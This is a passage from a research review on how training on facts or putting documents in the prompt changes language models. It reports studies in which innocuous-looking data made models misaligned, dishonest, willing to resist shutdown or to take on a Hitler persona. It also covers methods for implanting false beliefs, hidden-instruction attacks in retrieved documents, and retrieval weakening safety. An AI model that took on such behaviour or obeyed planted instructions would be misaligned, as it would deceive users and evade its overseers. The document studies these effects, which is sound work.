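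L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ L<sub>distill</sub>

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy. That copy had trained briefly on known facts to learn the question format, and λ was 1. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, ending less than 1.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising changes to the weights worked much worse, and so did LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. All methods of this kind left accuracy on the old facts between 78 and 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation. Accuracy on the old facts seems to depend on how much training changes the model's answers rather than its weights.

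If a developer wants to teach a format or style but no facts, training only the attention weights is even simpler. A model trained this way learned just 1 percent of the new facts and kept 93.1 percent of the old ones. Training only the MLPs gave almost the same result as training everything, with 94.1 percent of the new facts learned and 78.2 percent of the old ones kept. This fits the view that MLPs hold many of the facts, and it means freezing the attention weights doesn't protect old answers.

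Both methods also reduced forgetting when the training data was ordinary. With 15,000 examples of general instructions and responses, accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points under standard fine-tuning, 1.7 under self-distillation and 0.9 under attention-only training. Self-distillation produced slightly better responses than standard fine-tuning, while attention-only training produced somewhat worse ones.

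Another option is to train the model again on facts it has already learned, and the timing seems to matter. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar people, then on familiar ones. When familiar people made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. Ending with familiar people also helped with attributes that those examples didn't include, so the model wasn't just relearning the same answers.

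Small updates can also do some good. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, added between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model learned up to 500 almost perfectly and began to correctly answer some questions that weren't in its training data. But its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, declined as the number of new facts grew. Mixing in known facts gave the best balance of gains and losses, but with 3,000 new facts and ten known ones for each, the model had learned only 48 percent of the new facts after ten passes through the data.

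### Training on deliberately false facts

Developers sometimes try to remove a fact from a model, for example about a private person, by training it to give a false answer instead. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with making the true text less probable and with training the model to refuse, using facts about 200 public figures. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The last column is the share of responses without hallucination on HaluEval, a general test unrelated to these people.

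| Training | Target facts still known | Other facts still known | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.1 | 70.8 |
| Making the true text less probable (two methods) | 35–47 | 73–79 | 66 |
| Refusing to answer (two methods) | 45–52 | 69–74 | 85–92 |
| Giving false answers (three methods) | 28–62 | 41–53 | 38–45 |

The high scores for refusal are misleading, because a model that refuses too often may do well on this test. False answers did by far the most harm. The contrast was less clear on Mistral 7B, where one false-answer method scored about the same on HaluEval as one refusal method.

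Ye and colleagues conclude that the model picks up a general tendency to make things up. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The table shows that these models had also lost far more ordinary knowledge, which would itself make them get more questions wrong. Falsehood alone can't be the cause, because the places with random identifiers in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment were also invented, and a million of them did little harm. The false answers also contradict facts the model already holds about well-known people, which may matter more.

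The false texts also contradicted one another. One might place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in London. Ye and colleagues found that nearly half of the pairs of false texts they examined pushed the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true texts. They then wrote a consistent false biography for each person, which almost eliminated the conflict. With these biographies, the model forgot more of the target facts but kept 56.6 percent of its other knowledge, about the same as the 57.2 percent it kept with inconsistent texts. The contradictions therefore made the training less effective at removing the target facts, but something else caused most of the damage to other knowledge.

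### Facts that the model invented itself

A developer can check training text for surprising words or false claims before using it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text during training, so the developer can't check it beforehand. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. Ma and Hewitt used this kind of training to improve recall on trivia questions.

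Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that post-training also teaches models false claims they made up themselves. In their example, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and answers the question correctly. They trained six open models on trivia and on questions about a set of stories and articles. Using GPT-4.1-mini to check the reasoning, they found false claims in 25 to 55 percent of the sentences. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose it before and after the training step that rewarded the claim.

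After training, models chose the invented claims they had been rewarded for 4.83 points more often, on average. For invented claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted a claim made almost no difference. The increases lasted through a second round of training. When "None of the above" was among the options, models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

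A 5-point increase on a multiple-choice test is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a false claim from a list might not produce it unprompted in conversation. But the model also gave the false claims a higher probability when they measured it without answer options. A mild penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs reduced the effect by only about half a point. This is consistent with the success of self-distillation, because the penalty had a weight of 0.001 and the false claims came from the model's own outputs.

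This kind of leak is harder to predict than priming because there is no list of new facts to run through the old model. Developers can start by checking the hardest questions, where the effect was strongest, probably because the training method gives a correct attempt more weight when most other attempts at the same question fail.

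## How training on factual data can change a model's conduct

Priming and hallucination make a model's answers wrong, but training can also change its general behavior, such as how honest it is or what sort of person it writes like. In the best-known case, from early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it broadly misaligned, even in conversations unrelated to code. Later that year, they got similar effects from data that looks much more like a list of facts.

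### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using nineteenth-century names that are no longer used. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century, for example naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models trained the same way on modern bird names still answered as present-day assistants, so the age of the names must have caused the change.

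The same paper describes a dataset of 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and doesn't identify Hitler on its own, but a model trained on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. This is probably the clearest support for the worry that training on facts can change a model's behaviour for the worse, because someone checking the data one fact at a time would find nothing wrong.

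These effects don't appear in every training run. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports that some datasets lose their side effect when the training is repeated, and that Betley and colleagues saw the same thing. A developer who tests one trained copy of a model could therefore miss an effect that appears in the next copy.

### The persona explanation

A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely than others. Researchers at Anthropic call this the persona selection model. In its simplest form, it works like an update of probabilities:

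P(persona | data) ∝ P(persona) × P(data | persona)

Suppose a model initially treats a modern assistant as a million times more likely than a nineteenth-century naturalist, and each old bird name is ten times more likely to come from the naturalist. After six names the two are equally likely, and after eight the naturalist is 100 times more likely. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and may not follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows how many weak hints can add up to a large change.

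On this account, training on the articles about Marta Dunn should be fairly safe, because a present-day assistant could easily have written them. Training on scans of Kelby's newspapers from the 1890s would be riskier. The account is less useful for predicting the exact result, because several personas can fit the same data. For example, a modern birdwatcher with an interest in old names would also produce the list of birds.

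*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a version of this idea with prefixes, which are instructions placed before the user's text. Fine-tuning a model under one prefix may change its behavior only when that prefix is present, or in other contexts too. The researchers measured a direction in the model's hidden states for the persona it adopts under each prefix. When they first fine-tuned the model with no prefix, the two personas moved closer together, and the effects of later fine-tuning under a prefix spread more widely. They then deliberately brought the personas together by training the model on separate web text to respond alike with and without the prefix, and the effects of later fine-tuning again spread more widely.

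That second experiment is fairly good evidence that the distance between personas affects how far a change spreads. It also means the side effects of an update depend on what the developer has trained the model on before, so the same Kelby articles could have a narrow effect on one version of a model and a broad effect on the next.

The bird names can also be explained without a persona. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts disturb old ones whose subjects have similar hidden states. Old bird names may have hidden states close to those of other nineteenth-century text, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. If the model had adopted a persona, its answers about that persona's time should be consistent, while a loose association could make them inconsistent.

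### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Training can also change a model's conduct simply because the model acts on a fact it learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models take in false facts. For each false fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true, then had language models turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Researchers call this method synthetic document fine-tuning.

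Models trained on false facts usually acted and reasoned as if those facts were true, unless the facts were absurd. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In the tests, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Some effects extended to loosely related topics. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

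Slocum and colleagues then pressured the models by telling them they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. They also applied a probe, a simple classifier meant to separate true statements from false ones, to the hidden states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Could a probe detect it? |
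|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

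A fact like Dunn's election belongs in the first row. It is plausible, and only outdated training text contradicts it, so a developer can expect the model to treat it much like other facts it was trained on. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, didn't weaken Qwen3-32B's false beliefs either. The model sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice before settling on 450°F.

Models trained on obvious falsehoods behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether such a model acts on the false claim depends on the task's wording, so its conduct is hard to predict from the training data.

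Slocum and colleagues predicted how well a false fact would take hold from the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts, and it was a better predictor than asking the model how plausible the fact was. Sun and colleagues found that improbable words spread more into unrelated answers. A fact to which the original model gives a very low probability may therefore be both harder to implant and more likely to spread into unrelated answers, although the two groups measured probability in different ways.

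When the number of training documents was fixed, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how much the model used the fact elsewhere. Whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference. This is a little worrying for anyone who trains on text from the web, because a model may learn a false claim as true if many documents repeat it, even if their sources look unreliable.

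A model can learn a fact firmly and still bring it up where it isn't relevant. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special tag, which let the model associate constant discussion of the subject with the tag. Neither remedy eliminated the problem completely or made the model much less likely to treat the fact as true.

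*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined training and prompting by training models on synthetic documents with the relevant facts supplied in the prompt. The trained models believed facts in the prompt more than an ordinary model does, but gave way under repeated challenge more readily than models trained on the fact itself. Training on a fact gives a firmer belief, which is an advantage only if the fact is correct.

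### Searching for data with surprising effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, most of them built deliberately. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause a behaviour that someone reading them wouldn't expect.

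The researchers chose eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, suggesting driving after drinking, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, answering as if from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers.

They searched in four ways.

- A language model wrote descriptions of datasets, and another turned them into examples. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on each dataset. The search kept the descriptions that scored best for causing the behaviour and looking harmless, changed them slightly and repeated the process for 40 rounds. This produced 2,235 of the final datasets.
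- A model learned through reinforcement learning to rewrite ordinary answers so that training on them would make the behaviour more likely. This produced 882.
- A "teacher" model answered unrelated questions while under instructions to have the behaviour, and filters removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. This produced 3,454.
- A scoring method picked examples from an existing collection that became more probable when a model had those instructions. This produced only four.

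The search produced 9,119 candidates. The researchers rescored them with a stronger model that they had not used in the search, and kept the 6,575 that still raised the behaviour above the original model's level.

One dataset contains a present-day assistant's short tips on yellowing houseplants, stripped screws and packing for a trip. When the researchers asked the model trained on it what year it was, it replied "around 1892" and dated the Great Fire of London, which happened in 1666, to that year. The same model also said that it was in the 1950s. These answers fit a loose association with the past better than a consistent nineteenth-century persona, though a model of this size makes many historical mistakes anyway.

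Another dataset consists mainly of relaxed advice about cooking and homework. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". It also suggested setting up a bar in the back seat of a car.

The effects usually carried over to other models. When the researchers trained five more models from the Qwen and Llama families, 72 percent of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Of the datasets whose effects all three language-model judges failed to predict, 53 percent raised the behaviour in all five models, compared with 84 percent of those whose effects all three predicted. Effects that are hard to foresee may therefore depend more on the particular model.

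### How well people and models predict the effects

The researchers asked 25 people who work in machine learning to predict the effects of 64 datasets, and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each person read nine datasets, including the check, and chose from the eight behaviours. Most datasets cause several behaviours, so the main scoring accepts any behaviour the dataset causes. A stricter scoring accepts only the behaviour the search targeted. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the frontier model.

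| Scoring | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50 | 63 | 86 |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5 | 21 | 57 |

The 86 percent score overstates the model's skill because, when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the datasets happen to cause. The stricter score measures its skill better and is still far above the researchers' score. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model read whole datasets, while people saw ten examples unless they asked for more and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each.

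Choosing from a list is also much easier than a developer's real task, which is to predict side effects without one. Claude Opus 4.8 got four guesses, with no list, at what each dataset in the full collection would do. At least one guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19 percent of the datasets, and at least one partly matched it for another 37 percent. So a strong model that reads the data can warn of many side effects, but a developer who relies on it would miss a large share. Using a larger model as the judge didn't reliably help.

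All these forecasters saw only the data. A developer can also train a model and measure what happens, and Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the results follow a simple pattern. They compared how often a model shows a persona on the subject it trained on with how often it does so on other subjects. Across training settings, model sizes and the Qwen and Llama families, the two rates lie roughly on one line:

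Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate on the trained subject)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16 percent becomes −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, a model that shows the persona in 50 percent of answers on the trained subject will show it in 16 percent of answers elsewhere. If the first rate rises to 84 percent, the second rises to 50 percent.

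Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the line, so it reduces the spread to other subjects mainly by making the model learn less. Choosing which layers to train can change the slope. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers gave a shallower slope, so the model learned strongly on the trained subject and was less misaligned on others. If the slope b fell to 0.5 in the example, a rate of 84 percent on the trained subject would correspond to 31 percent on other subjects instead of 50 percent.

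This makes the size of a side effect easier to predict than you might expect, given how surprising the effect itself is. A developer still has to work out which behaviour to measure, and that is harder than predicting the size when the data consists of houseplant tips.

### The business-skills data in Claude Opus 4.7

According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, data for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a widely used model, more dishonest, and this came to light only after its release. Anthropic trained the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, without this training component, which had also covered robustness against adversarial agents.

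The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 fit this account. Overconfidence fell tenfold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 on one test, and Anthropic says the new model is about four times less likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. But Opus 4.8 did worse in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It was also easier to trick with hidden instructions while operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14 percent of the time, up from 0.46 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the loss of robustness is probably a side effect of removing the training.

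The two models differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the change came from removing one component. In web browsing, for example, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.7, although the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Retraining Opus 4.7 without the data would be a cleaner test. The case is good evidence that an experienced developer can miss a serious side effect before release. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on facts, because the data taught the model how to do business. Practising negotiation can teach a model to mislead people in a way that reading who runs Kelby can't.

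### How often ordinary facts would do this

The 6,575 datasets show that a determined search can easily find harmless-looking data with surprising effects, but not how common such data is. The search that rewrote dataset descriptions trained a model on about 24,000 datasets for each behaviour and kept only the successes. Most of the resulting examples are advice and instructions, with few new facts.

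Many of the effects are also small. The model that gave its year as around 1892 showed signs of living in the past in only 6 of 81 answers. When the researchers retrained on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, 34 percent of the datasets failed to reproduce the intended effect under that version's stricter rule.

This rule compares each dataset with random samples of ordinary data. They introduced it because fine-tuning on ordinary data was already enough to pass the original test for some behaviours, so some of the original 6,575 datasets may do no more than any short round of fine-tuning would. Under this rule, 6,915 datasets covering 18 behaviours passed. Surprising side effects are therefore real, but the original count of 6,575 is probably too high.

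*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compared a model's answers before and after knowledge editing, which changes particular weights to replace facts. The facts were not chosen to cause trouble. The method found a reliable difference in an average of 41 of 135 groups of prompts about personality and opinions. For a model retrained on long chains of reasoning, it found a reliable difference in 108 groups.

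Editing changed the answers only slightly. A judge that knew what difference to look for could tell the two models' answers apart with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences in tone or emphasis would also count towards this score, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were harmful. It suggests that changing facts can alter a model's conduct on other subjects, though usually by much less than the bird names did.

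Nobody has yet trained models on a large random sample of ordinary factual datasets and counted how many changed their general behaviour. A developer adding the news from Kelby has little reason to expect a new persona, but can't quantify the risk without that count. The practical option is to compare the model's behaviour before and after training on the news, using a wide range of unrelated prompts and several trained copies.

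## How predictably models use facts placed in the prompt

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so adding a report about Marta Dunn to a datastore can't alter the model's persona or its answers in conversations that never retrieve the report. The model's answer is harder to predict when the report is in its prompt. It may repeat the report or stick to Hollis, and details that have nothing to do with who won the election can affect which it does.

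### When a document contradicts the weights

Researchers call a disagreement between the prompt and the weights a knowledge conflict. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions, each with a source document, and created conflicts by altering the answer in the document by varying amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for treating agitation in adults. The source, a medical reference site, gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document.

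| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the unaltered document, and it ignored the extreme doses. But it accepted 45 mg, one and a half times the correct maximum, and rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer. This would have been hard to predict, even for someone who knew both numbers in advance.

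Across all the questions, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer in 60.8 percent of cases where its own answer had been right, compared with 31.3 percent for the 2024 version of Claude Opus. Both models accepted about 90 percent of the documents that corrected a mistake, so a model can reject more of the wrong documents without also rejecting more of the correct ones.

On average, the models were less likely to accept an altered answer the further it was from the truth. They were also less likely to follow the document when they were confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this second pattern to choose between the answers GPT-4o gave with and without the document. This raised its accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but the model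 also kept its own wrong answers more often.

### Newer models and a single false sentence

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models on 450 PopQA questions, putting one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent. In the middle two columns, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In the last column, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. That column covers 100 of the questions and leaves out replies that matched neither answer.

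| Model | False sentence alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

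Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer to switch from. But in another version of the test, the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer before giving the false sentence. When that earlier answer was right, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false one 98.2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 93.2 percent of the time.

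These rates are higher than those in *ClashEval*, but the tests are too different to show that newer models accept false information more readily. The three commercial models are fairly predictable here. They treat a document as correct unless the prompt gives them a reason not to, so they should normally answer Dunn instead of Hollis when given a report of Dunn's election, and repeat any mistake in the report too.

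### Plausibility, repetition and facts that change

Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge doesn't always work. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 this instruction along with passages that agreed with or contradicted its own answer. It gave its own answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible.

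That last figure may make the model look weaker than it is. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the model was often choosing between two defensible answers, with a whole passage supporting one of them. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned the model about errors. Still, an instruction may not protect the model from a well-written document.

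The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, can also fail. When Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-5.2 this instruction, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages consistent with its own knowledge. They also found that GPT-4o, when grading answers against a reference, sometimes marked a matching answer wrong because it contradicted the model's own knowledge. A model used to check a retrieval system can therefore be affected by the same conflict between its own knowledge and the text it is given.

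Repeating a passage made models follow it more, and worked about as well as adding an explanation of why it was right. The errors that remained after repetition tended to match whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. So five copies of one news agency's story about Kelby might influence a model more than a single correction, though they are no better as evidence.

What a model learned in training affects its answer more when the passages in the prompt disagree. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that models readily accept a coherent passage that contradicts what they learned, but favour the learned answer if another passage supports it. If the retriever returns both the election report and an old profile of Hollis, the profile could switch the model's answer back to Hollis.

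Facts that change may be especially hard to correct by putting a document in the prompt. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact changes over time or is disputed predicts a model's resistance to a contrary document better than the popularity of the fact's subject does. This would be a problem for retrieval, because changing facts are the ones people most need to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a measure of change. But his questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change, so his result is weak evidence about facts that do, such as who a city's mayor is.

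### How much the wording matters

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then prompted them for the capital. Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but did so 95 percent of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

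The change with "Of course" makes some sense, because the phrase hints that the answer is common knowledge. But dropping the question format and ending with "The capital of Poland is" raised the figure to 71 percent. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, made some models more likely to repeat the false capital and others less likely, by as much as 39 points among the newer ones. Only a coherent passage supporting the false claim had a consistent effect, making every model more likely to repeat it.

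Whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory can also depend on the model. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Further training after pretraining reduced the Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by 13 points on average but increased Ministral-3 Instruct's by 21 points. Fouilhé and colleagues had the models continue raw text without reasoning first, so chatbots may be more consistent in normal use. Even so, a developer who tests one model with one prompt template can't assume that the result holds for another model or template.

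A model may also fail to use a decisive fact in the prompt because a familiar association suggests a different answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for a Gemini model to 36.4 percent for a DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions to mislead, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use.

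### Why no fixed rule settles conflicts

A developer might hope to remove the uncertainty with a rule, such as always trusting the document. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why any such rule does badly somewhere. They score a system by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with nothing for declining to answer. If π is the share of documents that are right, the score of a fixed rule is

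S(π) = π × S<sub>right</sub> + (1 − π) × S<sub>wrong</sub>

where S<sub>right</sub> and S<sub>wrong</sub> are its scores with right and wrong documents.

With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the document scored 64 to 72 with right documents and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. A method that scores 70 with right documents and −60 with wrong ones would score 57 overall if 90 percent of the documents were right, but 5 if half were. Without documents, the model answered 43.4 percent correctly and 44.6 percent wrongly, for a score of −1.2. Following documents is therefore better than relying on memory if more than about 45 percent of them are right. On an easier subject where memory alone scored 60, more than 92 percent would have to be right.

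The size of the disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show which is right. The AdaCAD method pushes the model towards the document in proportion to how far the document changes its predictions. When Llama 3.1 8B was given false documents on questions it could answer unaided, it gave wrong answers 70 percent of the time with AdaCAD and 20 percent without it. Without AdaCAD, it mostly declined to answer.

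Pham Van and Tran had better results when the model wrote down what it knew in separate notes. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B could answer unaided, it still answered correctly after being given a false document 67 percent of the time with its notes and 8.2 percent without them. Their full system also estimates how reliable each note is and requires the developer to supply π, the share of documents that are right, which many developers don't know. The system scored 45.3 overall, against 29.4 for the best existing method, but it gave no benefit on questions where the model lacked the knowledge.

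### Passages that don't contain the answer

A retrieved passage can also be on the right topic without answering the question, like the guide to Kelby's market. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer from them. A system can check this while running because the check doesn't require knowing the true answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93 percent of 115 human-labelled examples.

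Adding passages to the prompt made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them. The share fell from 100 to 18.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is intended, because the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

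The leading models were still right 35 to 62 percent of the time when the passages were insufficient, so refusing to answer in every such case would be too strict. Sometimes they already knew the answer or could fill a gap from memory, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining.

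Longer prompts can make it harder for a model to use the right passage. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 92.2 percent, but Claude Opus's fell from 93.9 to 84.3 percent. The extra documents also weakened the influence of false ones. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer for a false one in 58.2 percent of cases with one document and 38.3 percent with five.

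### False documents and hidden instructions

In May 2024, Google's search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to a joke on a forum and a satirical article. Nobody had set out to mislead the model, but an attacker could exploit the same tendency to repeat false claims from retrieved documents. The attacker would only need to get a false page into the datastore and would not need access to the weights.

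The rates at which models repeat false statements, up to 99 percent in Jeripity Venkata's test, apply only when the statement is already in the prompt. To reach the prompt, a false page in a large datastore has to rank highly for the question, and it may then have to compete with accurate pages.

A document can also contain instructions meant for the model, such as an order to ignore the user. This can be more serious than a false fact, because a model that can use tools may act on the instructions. Newer models aren't always more resistant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was easier to trick in this way than Opus 4.7 while operating a computer. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that making models follow documents more closely could increase this risk. A developer who wants the model to rely on the facts in the report about Dunn therefore also has to train it not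 to follow instructions in the report.

### Less safe answers from safe documents

Documents can change how a model behaves even when nothing in them is false or malicious. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, each asked with and without a set of five Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, and Llama 3 70B, one of the 11 models, judged that 94.7 percent of the sets contained no harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for six of the models.

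| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with retrieval. They sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding the police. They also sometimes added harmful details from their own weights, even when told to use only the documents. One document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

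An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to prompts with documents, because most of the prompts used in that training have none. The instruction to answer from the documents may also contribute, since the prompts without documents had a different instruction. Gemma's low rates are misleading, because it was poor at using documents and refused 22 percent of harmless questions.

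These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones, and the effect was small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apart from Gemma, the models ranked mostly the same on safety with retrieval as without it. A developer can therefore choose a model using tests without documents, but needs to add documents to measure how safe the finished system is.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

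Few experiments have compared the side effects of training on texts and putting the same texts in the prompt. Sun and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group that measured priming, put each of their 1,320 strange texts in a prompt, followed by the same unrelated openings they had used after training. The probability of the key word in the text was a much weaker predictor of priming than it had been after training, when it predicted priming well, though the pattern was still visible for some words, such as "electrician".

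This is encouraging, but it means only that surprising words no longer stand out as the ones that leak. The total amount of leakage may be no lower. If some words do leak from the prompt, surprise is also a less useful warning sign for developers than it is with training.

Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests with several documents suggest that models combine facts in the prompt more easily than facts in the weights. The reversal curse should also matter less for facts in the prompt, because attention can use both names in a sentence about Dunn and Kelby, whichever one the question mentions. But Slocum and colleagues found that training makes a fact firmer. A model can stop using a fact from the prompt as soon as the instruction changes.

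### What clearing the prompt fixes

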